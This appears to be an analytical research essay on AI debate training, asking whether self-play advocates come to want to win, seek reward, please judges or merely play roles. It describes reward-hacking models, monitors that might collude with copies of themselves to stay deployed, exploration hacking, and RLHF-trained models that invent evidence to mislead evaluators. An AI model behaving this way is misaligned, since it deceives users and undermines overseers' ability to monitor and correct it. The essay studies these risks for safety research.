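The essay's reassurance was also narrower than its title suggests. It applied to models that get general pretraining followed by light tuning on human feedback, and it explicitly excluded training meant to produce agents. When a commenter asked about very long training on rich tasks with rewards for outcomes, the essay's author agreed that this "could be a very bad idea." Long self-play in which one copy of a model must beat another looks more like the training that worried the commenter than the kind the essay defended.

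### Wanting the side to win and wanting the score

In an ordinary training debate, an advocate that wants B to prevail behaves the same way as one that wants a high score. Their behavior differs when winning no longer earns the point. Suppose the hospital truthfully tells both advisers that, for this patient only, the point will go to the adviser whose drug the doctor rejects. If B's adviser wants the doctor to prescribe B, it would still show her the damaging report on A. If it wants the point, it would withhold the report, and the doctor would probably prescribe A.

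A fault in the scoring program would also distinguish them. If the program credited whichever adviser wrote last, the reward-seeker would try to write last and would no longer focus on the drugs. Redwood Research describes an extreme version in which a model finds a bug that lets it overwrite the reward used for training, and exploits it even though the logged reward stays low.

A reward-seeker's opposition is thus less dependable than that of a model that seeks victory, but it is easier to steer. Redwood Research suggests that developers might redirect a fitness-seeker without further training by describing the new scoring rule in its prompt, provided that the model trusts them. By that reasoning, the hospital could get the doctor's reward-seeking advisers to oppose each other by promising to score each one on whether its drug prevailed in this conversation on checked evidence. The promise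 would have to be honest, because Redwood Research expects that future models will keep learning during use and would notice repeated lies about rewards. It is less clear what a reward-seeker does when it believes nobody is scoring it, although it may go on acting as if it were in training.

Two copies of a reward-seeking model would oppose each other in a scored debate, even though they run on the same weights. *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. The two seats in a debate have different rewards, so they are separate episodes, and neither copy has a stake in the other's score. Redwood Research makes the same argument about monitoring, where a developer sets one copy of a model to watch another for misbehaviour. It expects a reward-seeking monitor to report the other copy, since the monitor gains nothing by covering up and risks a low score. The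 argument fails once an attack is too subtle for developers to recognise even after the monitor has pointed it out, because the monitor then has no reason to expect a reward for reporting. Debate has the same limit, since B's advocate gains by exposing an error in A's case only if the judge can see that it is an error.

Another member of the family, which Redwood Research calls a deployment influence-seeker, would remove the opposition between the advocates. It aims to be the model that developers select and use, and it would give up reward for that. Both of the doctor's advisers run on the same weights, so the same model stays in use whichever drug she prescribes, and the advisers' strongest shared interest would be keeping her trust. If A's advocate caught B's advocate forging a trial report, exposing the forgery would win the argument for A but would also give the hospital a reason to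 withdraw the model. Redwood Research thinks there is some chance that an influence-seeking monitor would choose not to report another copy of itself for this reason.

Redwood Research also describes a milder possibility, a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever earns reward. After debate training, such a model might argue forcefully for B because it thinks the doctor wants a forceful argument. It would look like an advocate that wants to win. But if she convinced it that she would rather hear about B's weaknesses, it might describe them, while an advocate that really wanted to win would have to be pushed to do so.

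Redwood Research expects real models to have a mixture of these motives. A mixture could still serve the doctor, since a small wish to win is enough for disclosure when no other motive opposes it. But another motive, such as wanting the hospital to keep the model, could give the model a reason not to disclose.

### When both advocates can get what they want

So far the two advocates' payoffs have added up to a constant. A forum post of July 2020 argued that this property is essential to debate, and that friendly-looking changes to the scoring would break it. Suppose B's advocate notices a real but hard-to-explain flaw in the case for A. If it keeps quiet, it has a 50% chance of winning. If it raises the flaw, there is a 10% chance that the judge gets confused, and otherwise its chance of winning is 55%. If a confused judge splits the points evenly, raising the flaw is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1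 × 0.5 = 0.545, which is more than 0.5, so the advocate raises it. If a confused judge gives both sides nothing, raising the flaw is worth only 0.495, so the advocate keeps quiet.

Penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate deprives the judge of a fact she needed, though the penalty sounds reasonable. The penalty for overlong critiques in Kenton and colleagues' training could have a similar effect, because it falls on the critic alone. A critic whose best objection takes a long explanation may score higher by making a weaker objection that is shorter to explain.

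In the discussion below the post, its author split the problem of making debate work into three parts. First, developers have to ensure that the debaters only want the human to pick them, and try to achieve this only with words. Second, they have to ensure that a debater can get picked only by convincing her that its answer is better, and not by, say, manipulating her or persuading her to reward both sides. Third, they have to ensure that the debaters convince her only of things that are safe and useful. He thought it fair to rely on the opposing debater for help with manipulation and bad advice, but not with the debaters' basic aims, since a developer with a single AI system already has that problem. Whether the doctor's advisers want to win is a question about their basic aims, so by his reasoning having an opponent does not help answer it.

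Some proposals deal with manipulation by isolating the judge. *The “AI Debate” Debate* suggests putting the human moderator in a sealed box and ending the debate when she leaves it, so that the debaters gain nothing by persuading her to do something outside. This could work for training, but it doesn't help the doctor, who consults the advisers so that she can leave and act on their advice.

A commenter on the same post objected that "winning the debate" is an abstraction, and that a model learns from events that accompanied winning in training. Any of those events could become its goal instead. Two debaters that learned different goals this way could both achieve them at the judge's expense.

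For example, suppose that in training the judge always praised the advocate whose drug she chose. A's advocate learned the goal of getting its drug prescribed, and B's advocate learned the goal of getting praise for its arguments. These goals always conflicted in training, but both can be met if the doctor prescribes A and compliments B's advocate on a clear and balanced summary. B's advocate can then leave out the damaging report about A, which might have spoiled the tone, and A's advocate has no reason to object. Both advocates achieve their goals, but the doctor's confidence in A rises from 70% to 83% because she takes the silence as evidence in A's favor.

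The post's author replied that a developer with a single AI system has to solve this problem anyway, so he didn't count it against debate in particular. Self-play offers a more direct answer. The commenter had accepted that debate could work with either stand-in, as long as both debaters learned the same one. One model trained on both sides is much less likely to have conflicting ideas of victory than two models trained separately. But this answer needs three qualifications.

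Advocates with identical weights can still have different stand-in goals, because their prompts can call up different ones. This is most likely in the proposer-and-critic form. Alice could learn to want the judge to accept her solution, while Bob learns to want the judge to agree that he found a mistake. The judge can satisfy both by accepting the solution and agreeing that it contains a trivial mistake. Bob scores badly whenever that happens in training, so the mismatch could persist only in situations that were rare in training. The doctor's advisers are less likely to have this problem, because their prompts differ only in the name of the drug.

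Two advocates that learned the same stand-in for victory may still not oppose each other. Let w(A) be how far the outcome satisfies A's advocate and w(B) how far it satisfies B's. If the two are copies with matching prompts, w is the same function with the drugs swapped. In training, w followed the reward, so w(A) + w(B) was constant, but copying doesn't guarantee that the sum stays constant in a new situation. If both copies learned to want the reader to say that they had argued their side well, a polite doctor can satisfy both completely. If she tends to praise clear summaries of a drug's strengths, B's advocate has no reason to bring up a trial about A's weaknesses. Sharing weights therefore makes the advocates' goals symmetrical but not necessarily opposed, as the doctor needs them to be. They are opposed if the stand-in is something only one side can have, such as being the drug she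 prescribes.

Two advisers with perfectly opposed goals can still agree on what to recommend if they hold different beliefs. The commenter raised this case too, and the author replied that he was assuming the debaters to be copies of each other, which would rule out most such cases. But copies can still hold different beliefs if they have read different things. Suppose the doctor gives each adviser only the file on its own drug, and each file is encouraging. Each adviser thinks there is a 60% chance that a trial due next year will favour its drug, and only a 50% chance that the doctor would choose its drug today. Both will advise her to wait, although they can't both be right and the patient may suffer from the delay. Giving both advisers the same documents removes most of this problem, since copies that read the same evidence should reach much the same conclusions. Separate files also put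 the doctor in the position of Gentzkow and Kamenica's drug-company customers, which is another reason to avoid them.

A final worry is that two copies of the model could fall into a truce during training, in which neither attacks the other's case and each gets an average reward of one half. Zero-sum scoring makes this truce unstable in principle. If one copy attacks and its chance of winning rises to 60%, the update makes attacking more likely. The other copy's loss doesn't cancel this, because each copy's text is credited only with its own reward. But the size of the update includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model attacks at all. At p = 0.001, the update is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5, and if the model never attacks, training cannot reinforce attacking.

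This is one reason Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning assurance that training has tried enough alternatives that the model isn't missing any substantial reward. With such a guarantee, developers could be fairly confident that the model was playing the debate game nearly as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues leave how to obtain one to future research.

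## The view that training teaches persuasion or judge-pleasing, or leaves a helpful assistant in place

A model can become very good at winning debates without acquiring any goal about who wins. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the general argument for this in 2022. A policy-gradient update strengthens the computations that produced a rewarded act, so it can't strengthen reasoning such as "this will bring reward, so I'll do it" unless that reasoning has already occurred. Turner saw no special reason for it to occur early in training. In his example of a trash-collecting agent, he compared reward to the color of the walls, pointing out that if the room happened to have blue walls, nobody would expect the agent to start clearing trash for the sake of blue walls.

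An advocate might learn to debate in the same way. In one training debate, B's advocate opens with a short summary, cites a trial, answers A's best point and wins. The update strengthens these habits. After many thousands of updates, the model writes an excellent case for whichever drug its prompt names, but the doctor's eventual choice has no influence on what it writes.

Turner also argued that selection for high reward doesn't settle whether a model will pursue reward. Training favours models that get high reward, but it equally favours anything that always accompanies high reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain spot, and that spot is the only red thing around, training selects for reaching red things as strongly as for getting reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most humans don't pursue that as an end.

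For a language model, the weakest premise is that the relevant thoughts are rare early in training. The model has already learned what debates and winners are from pre-training on human text, and it is often prompted to win. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their debaters that winning the game was the primary objective. A model given that prompt can think about winning from the first update. Turner accepted a version of this point in 2025. He wrote that in 2022 he hadn't understood that pre-training would make thoughts about reward possible so early, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. He now thinks experiments are needed to settle the question.

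The main reply to Turner is that the general pursuit of a goal may itself be the computation that reward strengthens. A procedure for working out what the judge cares about gains strength from every debate, as in the earlier example of the ten tricks, while a habit of citing trials gains strength only from debates where trials matter. Turner grants that training on a wide range of tasks could favour reward-directed thinking for this reason.

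*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested a simpler case of this adding-up by training a model on 64 problems with an automatic checker that accepted the right answer to each problem and one designated wrong answer. The number of accepted wrong answers stayed constant, while the number of problems sharing the same one varied. The more problems shared a wrong answer, the more the model exploited it, in three training set-ups and at every learning rate at which training converged. Whether the exploit grew or shrank over training depended on the step size. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

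So shared weights do seem to accumulate whatever works in many situations. But this experiment spread a fixed string of text, not a goal. If every judge likes a confident opening summary, that habit could spread through debate training in the same way without giving the model any goal about the verdict. The reply to Turner is right that breadth matters, but training could strengthen broadly useful habits as well as a goal of winning.

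### Goals that training can't tell apart

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Because reaching the coin had always meant reaching the end, the training reward had not favoured one goal over the other.

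In debate, the winning advocate has usually also written the more convincing text, and the judge usually ends up agreeing with it. Suppose one model wants to win and another simply writes the most polished case it can, and their chances of winning differ in only one debate in 100, perhaps where a bare table of results would win and a polished essay would lose. If the first model wins 75% of those debates and the second wins 25%, their average rewards differ by 0.005. A single win-or-lose result has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average over 10,000 debates has a standard error of 0.005, as large as the difference. Training would therefore favour the wish to win only very weakly.

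The developer's records may not show which goal a model learned either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. The share of answers that are correct equals the share the checker accepts, multiplied by the fraction of accepted answers that are right. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while that fraction falls from 50% to 30%, correctness falls from 30% to 24%, although the rising acceptance curve looks like progress. In the paper's experiment, when half the accepted answers were wrong at the start, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout the recorded training. When one in ten was wrong, both rose. The paper also gives three different rules for which answers count as correct, all consistent with the same training record, and the checker's observations couldn't determine which rule applied. A developer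 who logs only debate verdicts faces a similar problem with goals, because a wish to win and a habit of polished writing could produce nearly the same log.

Self-play with assigned sides should not reward a model for agreeing with the judge about the verdict. If the judge leans towards A, endorsing that view helps the model in one seat and hurts it in the other, so the updates cancel. But self-play should still encourage other writing that the judge likes. For example, complimenting her on her careful reading might move the score towards whichever advocate does it. The updates from both seats would then strengthen the habit, as they did for the habit of favouring the assigned drug.

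Debaters that choose their own answers can also be rewarded for agreeing with the judge's verdict. Carro and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned their own views to side with the judge more readily when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models studied did so more readily in debates.

### Models that learned to convince people

The best-known experiment on learned persuasiveness used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without an opposing debater. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to get higher predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this makes a model right more often or only better at seeming right.

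Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model was given a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one answer and argued for it. One version of the training reward imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another came from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. In the second task, a model wrote programs. In a pilot study, human evaluators had checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available.

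They then showed outputs from before and after training to new people, without telling them which were which. For the question task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten computing students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two question versions and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. When the answer was wrong, the share of evaluators who accepted it rose a great deal:

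| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators got worse without being careless. They used the full three minutes on the question task both before and after training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly, contradicted itself less, and made causal errors that were harder to spot. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators had trouble reading, so they relied on running tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program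 passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

The evaluators' tests played no part in training, so the skill of getting wrong work accepted carried over to people the model had never encountered. In the same way, a persuasive advocate could do well with the doctor even though only a model had judged it in training. The carryover doesn't show that the model had a goal of convincing anyone, because a habit of writing dense code would have the same effect.

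Other researchers have seriously weakened the result as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the model couldn't learn to answer them correctly. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. In their reproduction, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

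Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, though they tested only one of the three set-ups this way. When they kept the newer model but went back to shortened passages for it and no passage for the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so these results don't show whether the arguments became more convincing. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already had effects in products trained on users' feedback.

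Their criticism makes the original result less relevant to a normal assistant but arguably more relevant to an assigned advocate. The repair worked by giving the model access to a correct answer that the judge could recognise. An advocate whose prompt assigns it the worse drug can't earn reward by choosing the better one, however much text it reads. Much like the model with the shortened passages, it can improve mainly by learning to sound right. A proposer that chooses its own answer, like Alice, doesn't have this constraint. But the models that Wen and colleagues trained had no opponent to point out an invented quotation, and an opponent could keep such quotations from earning reward if the judge can check them.

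The evidence for judge-pleasing is broader. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Sharma and co-authors, who found that human raters in one of Anthropic's datasets were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well under models of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and another in which they endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they heard. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

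A developer who starts debate training from a commercial assistant probably starts with a model that already tends to agree with its reader. Self-play with assigned sides should weaken this tendency inside debates, by the cancellation described above, but the model may treat the doctor's conversation more like a consultation than a debate. Whether the tendency returns there depends on how much of it debate training leaves in place.

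### An assistant playing a part

Debate training might leave the helpful assistant almost unchanged. On this view, the advocate is a part that the assistant plays because it is prompted to, as an actor plays a villain without becoming one. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described chatbots in terms of role play in 2023, and Anthropic researchers have since developed a related idea in more detail.

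*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the fact that a language model first learns to predict text. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, the model has to represent what each rival believes and wants, so it learns to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is original, and they list Shanahan's work among its forerunners.

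The account predicts that training will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the rewarded response to the prompt. For example, models that learn to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests start expressing a desire to harm people, presumably because someone who sabotages code is likely to be malicious. The wider change doesn't appear if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, since writing it then only shows that the character follows instructions.

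For the doctor's advisers, the procedure gives a fairly reassuring answer as long as the training prompt openly says "argue for drug B". A decent character could argue well for B on request, so after training the Assistant would be a better debater with the same concern for the patient. But if training also rewards invented quotations, as it did for Kenton and colleagues' critic, the prompt no longer excuses the character's behavior. Someone who fabricates evidence in a medical debate is probably dishonest elsewhere too, so on this account we should expect fabrication to spread beyond debates.

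A model that is playing a role may still want to win. If it plays a committed barrister, that character wants to win, and playing it faithfully includes looking for evidence that hurts the other side. The wish would then come from the prompt and from the lawyers in the pre-training text. If so, a model with no debate training should show the same wish when prompted to act as an advocate, and the strength of the wish should depend on how the prompt describes the role. "You represent the maker of drug B" might produce a fiercer opponent than "list the advantages of drug B", even after identical training. For the theorems on competing advisers, the source of the preference doesn't matter, provided the preference lasts for the whole conversation.

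Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the role-play account explains. At one extreme they describe, the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. At the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. Anthropic's announcement of the *persona selection model* raises two related doubts. Later training might add goals that belong to no character, and longer, more intensive training might make models less like characters. Both doubts apply to debate, because millions of self-play debates would be intensive training. The role-play account is therefore more likely to hold for a lightly trained debater than for a heavily trained one.

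A more direct test is to give a model a character and then reward it for acting against that character. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They first trained it on a short constitution with five rules. Three were serious (avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation), and two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. The arbitrary preferences made it easy to see how well the model had learned the character. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

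Without the character training, the share of rewritten requests that got a harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With it, the share reached 60% after 60 steps, but by 120 steps the two models' shares were about the same. The share still reached 65% when Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded the model for following its constitution on some of the other prompts during the second stage. Character-trained models also learned to cheat on programming tasks when the researchers rewarded cheating.

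Some of the character survived outside the rewarded behaviour. The character-trained models still cheated less than the original on written tasks that didn't resemble the programming ones, and after the harmful-request training they lied barely more often on a separate test. The learned behaviour was also partly tied to the code format. When Khursheed and colleagues gave the original model the same training, it became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests rewritten as code, but hardly more willing to answer the plain versions.

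Debate training pushes against an assistant's character less than this, because arguing for an assigned side is a way of following instructions. It pushes most directly against admitting that the other side is right, and critics in some debate experiments did stop conceding as training went on. By analogy with the gpt-oss results, an assistant could come out of debate training unwilling to concede inside a debate but otherwise much the same. That would still be a problem for the doctor, whose conversation with two opposed advisers looks a lot like a debate.

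The models' reasoning suggests how the old character and the new behaviour could coexist. In the character-trained models, 92% of harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% in the original model. One such reason was that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". An honest assistant that debate training had rewarded for hiding bad news about A might similarly reason that the doctor has another adviser to report it, and so withhold the trial while keeping its rule about honesty.

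### Arguing with and against one's own view

If an advocate model is still an assistant with its own opinions, those opinions might affect how well it argues. Carro and colleagues tested this in the same study that found models siding with the judge. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each of four models for its view five times and took the most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's view changed, which left 145.

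In the main debates, each pair of models argued both sides of every question, with three turns each of about 200 words. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged them, with instructions to be objective. Carro and colleagues computed Elo ratings, as used in chess, from the results. Overall, o3 scored +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 scored +12.9, and the other two were below zero. All four had higher ratings when arguing for what they believed, and the ratings of GPT-4o and Gemini fell sharply when they argued against it. Models that advised the judge without an opponent also won more often on the side they believed.

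This fits the idea that the advocate role doesn't fully replace the assistant's own view. But the judge may have produced much of the effect. On a given question, it chose the same side in 84.5% of its verdicts, regardless of who was arguing or how well, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge and the debaters tend to hold the same beliefs, as models trained on similar text might, a debater arguing for its own view is usually also arguing for the judge's. A second test also suggests that the judge contributed to the effect. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the ones that went against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

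So the models could argue well for positions they didn't hold, and may even have tried harder for them. If both of the doctor's advisers privately think A is better, this experiment gives her little reason to fear that B's advocate will argue weakly. It does suggest that a judge who shares the advisers' view will give B's case less weight than it deserves. None of these models had been through debate training, and no human judged them, so the result describes a likely starting point for training but doesn't show the outcome.

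### When winning and its substitutes come apart

Winning usually coincides with persuading, pleasing and helping the doctor. When it doesn't, B's advocate will behave differently depending on which of these goals it has, if any, or whether its goal is winning itself. The doctor could tell these goals apart in three ways. She could announce at the start that she leans towards A, say that she will read only a plain table of trial results, or end the debate and ask B's advocate which drug it would choose for this patient.

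| What the model learned | She says she leans towards A | She will read only a table | She ends the debate and asks for its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wish to win | Argues against her leaning | Picks the results that help B most | Still says B |
| Persuasiveness | Writes a strong case for B | Sends a polished table, whether or not it would change her mind | Drops the case, since she no longer wants one |
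| Judge-pleasing | Softens the case for B | Picks results that confirm her leaning | Says A |
| An assistant playing a part | Argues for B, as she asked | Picks results for B, or sends all of them | Says which drug it thinks is better |

The first change exposes a judge-pleaser well but does little to separate the other three, since a skilled persuader also adapts its case to a sceptical reader. The table is more informative because it removes the style that training rewarded. A model whose goal is the verdict will look for the damaging report on A even though a single table row leaves no room for good writing. A model with only a persuasive style has no particular reason to prefer that row.

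The third change separates the assistant from the advocate only if the assistant notices that its role has ended. An assistant that stays in its role would still recommend B, and so would a model that wants B to win. If the doctor then asks both advisers the same question and they give the same answer, their opposition was probably part of a role. If each still recommends its own drug, she can't tell from that alone whether they are committed opponents or two copies of an assistant still following their prompts.

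## The view that good play is enough and no wish to win is needed

The theorems about competing advisers don't cover what goes on inside an adviser. The doctor's calculation uses only an adviser's policy, the rule that determines what it shows for any evidence it might hold. In the drug example, she is right 82.6% of the time because B's advocate shows every damaging report on A and forges none. An advocate that does this out of habit is as useful to her as one that wants her to prescribe B. So if debate training leads each model to argue as a player who wanted to win would, she sees the same evidence and can draw the same conclusions from silence, without anyone having to find out what the models want.

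The best-known formal result about debate also concerns good play rather than a wish to win. Irving and colleagues worked out which questions a judge can settle when both debaters play optimally. Whether a debater plays optimally depends on the statements it makes, which it could arrive at by calculation or by habit. Theorems of this sort assume that the players are capable enough, not that a developer can give them a goal.

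### Whether debate presupposes a motivated model

A commenter on Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* disputed its claim that debate assumes a model motivated by its training signal. The theoretical part of the 2018 debate paper does assume that each agent maximises its probability of winning. But the commenter thought the idea made enough sense without that part, as a way to do reinforcement learning on a system too capable for people to safely rate its answers directly.

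The commenter had asked Geoffrey Irving for a definitive answer, and Irving only partly agreed. He said debate is motivated by modelling agents as optimised to increase their reward, and that it attempts to write down a reward function that is harder to hack. Since he also thinks strong agents come to seek reward, the distinction matters less to him than to Turner.

Another commenter agreed with the first and described using debate under the most pessimistic assumptions. Developers would assume that the AI might have any motives and would try to make it incapable of causing a catastrophe. They would have to worry about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain behaviour in training so that training can't reinforce it, but debate might still add considerable value. A less pessimistic developer might assume that the AI has bad long-range goals but doesn't prefer colluding with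 other AIs to working with people, perhaps because people pay it. The commenter thought debate would work well in that case and for any other misalignment that does its damage over many actions that people can assess one at a time.

The two commenters seem right about debate as a training method. In training, the debate exists to produce a score, and the score is accurate if both copies argued well on that occasion, whatever their reasons. But this defence doesn't cover the doctor's situation. She needs the advisers to argue well about one patient, in a conversation that no judge will mark, and she can't wait for the errors to average out over many prescriptions.

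Good play may not determine what the judge sees. Theorems about debate games often show that honesty is always a winning strategy without showing that it is the only one, so two equally good players could show the judge different things. In practice, reinforcement learning may not find the equilibrium that a theorem describes.

### A theory in which the designers hold the preferences

If the models don't need preferences, someone else might still have them. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a person who consults several AI models, none of which shares her interests. The strategic players are mainly the companies that design the models. Each company commits to a rule for how its model continues any conversation by fixing the model's weights and deploying it. The user knows the rules, decides how to question the models, and then acts on what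 she has learned. Each company anticipates this and picks the rule that serves it best, given the other companies' rules.

In this model, a deployed system only has to follow its rule and needn't want anything. Collina and colleagues add that AI systems that train other AI systems could replace the human designers.

Their central assumption concerns the designers' payoffs. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff when she takes action a and the truth is y, and let U₁, …, U_k be the payoffs of the k designers, all between 0 and 1. There must be weights w₁, …, w_k, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action and every truth:

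|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The convex hull of the designers' payoffs is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition is that the user's payoff lies within ε of that set, up to a constant, so no single designer's payoff has to be close to hers.

Their illustration happens to be a doctor who consults medical models made by drug companies. Each company prefers good treatment, all else being equal, but also wants her to prescribe its own drug. One company's sale is another's lost sale, so the biased parts cancel in the average and leave the doctor's own interest. Here are some invented payoffs for two drugs:

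| Prescription and truth | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B | Average of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, and A is better | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A, but B is better | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B, and B is better | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B, but A is better | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

When B is the better drug, the maker of A still prefers that the doctor prescribe A (0.6 against 0.4). But the average matches the doctor's payoff in every row, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

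Collina and colleagues prove that the user then does well in every Nash equilibrium of the game between the designers. They prove this by considering what would happen if one designer switched to the rule a perfectly helpful designer would choose. Suppose both companies' models can find the damaging report on A from the earlier example, and both hide it. The doctor always prescribes A, which gives A's maker an average payoff of 0.88 and B's maker 0.28. If either company switched to full disclosure, the doctor would prescribe B whenever the report existed, and the payoffs would become 0.80 and 0.46. B's maker would gain by switching, so both companies hiding the report can't be an equilibrium.

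The same reasoning works in general because the doctor's payoff is the average of the makers' payoffs. If disclosure would help her, it would raise that average, so at least one maker would gain by disclosing. In equilibrium no maker can gain this way, so her payoff must already be at most 2ε below what she would get with a perfectly helpful adviser. This requires that any one of the models could tell her what she needs, and that she would act on it in the same way whichever model told her.

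The guarantee weakens quickly as the payoffs match less closely. In the table, a correct prescription is worth 0.4 more than a wrong one, so an ε of only 0.02 allows a loss of 0.04, or ten percentage points of accuracy.

Advisers that care only about their own side winning fail the condition. Suppose A's advocate gets 1 if the doctor prescribes A and 0 otherwise, and B's advocate gets the reverse. No weighted average of these payoffs depends on which drug is better. The closest match to the doctor's payoff has ε = 0.2, so the theorem permits a loss of 0.4, which is the whole difference between always being right and always being wrong. The theorem therefore requires advisers with opposed biases to share some concern for the patient. That concern can be slight, because larger weights can magnify it, and Collina and colleagues note that the result still holds if the weights add up to more than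 one. A purely zero-sum reward includes no shared concern, so larger weights don't help.

Ravindran and Cui's theorem covers purely opposed advisers, but Collina and colleagues point out that in the standard setting its condition can hold only if every possible truth calls for a different action. The doctor has only two drugs to choose from, and there are many possible truths, since A could be slightly better, much better, or better only for younger patients, so the condition fails. Outside the simplified example with two truths, she has to rely on Milgrom and Roberts's argument that an adviser gains by showing her favourable evidence she can check.

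### One developer behind both advocates

In debate training, a single developer fixes the weights of both advocates, even when one is prompted to argue for A and the other for B. The weighted average then has only one term, so the condition requires this developer's interests to match the doctor's to within ε. This is the ordinary problem of trusting the company that made your adviser.

If the developer had a sponsorship deal with the maker of A, and so shared its payoffs, it would want both advocates to hide the report, since its payoff would then be 0.88 instead of 0.80. No rival could gain by breaking the arrangement. If the developer had no stake in either drug and wanted good prescriptions, it would want both advocates to disclose the report, but then the doctor would be relying on the developer's good intentions instead of on competition.

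The best reply is that training can take the place of the two designers. Each seat's updates strengthen whatever raises that seat's score, so self-play does roughly what two rival companies would do with their own models. If self-play reached an equilibrium, neither seat could have scored more by arguing differently, and the proof uses that property. On this account, the opposed interests were in the scoring, and the deployed weights preserve what the competition produced.

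I think this reply is right in principle and is probably the strongest argument that no wish to win is needed. But a judge's verdict set the payoffs in the contest, while the deployed advisers face a doctor whose prescription matters to her patient. If the judge rewarded invented quotations, the weights preserve an equilibrium in which advocates invent quotations. The payoffs were also purely zero-sum, so the theorem of Collina and colleagues still wouldn't apply, and a defender of this view would need one of the older results.

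Using two copies of one model also removes another way to meet the convex-hull condition. Collina and colleagues suggest that developers might each aim at the user's interests and miss in random directions, so that with many models the errors largely cancel. To test this, they gave a language model a handwritten prompt to play the "human" and had it evaluate 1,000 ethical scenarios. They then had a model rephrase the prompt 100 times to produce up to 100 imperfect imitations. The best weighted average of the imitations matched the original much better than any single imitation did. They found the same pattern with film ratings, and when they compared real people's answers to opinion surveys with those of various language models.

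Averaging across two copies of a model assigned to opposite sides cancels their biases towards A and B, but not the errors they share from the same training run. An interest in staying in use, like that of Redwood Research's influence-seeker, would be identical in both copies, so averaging would not remove it.

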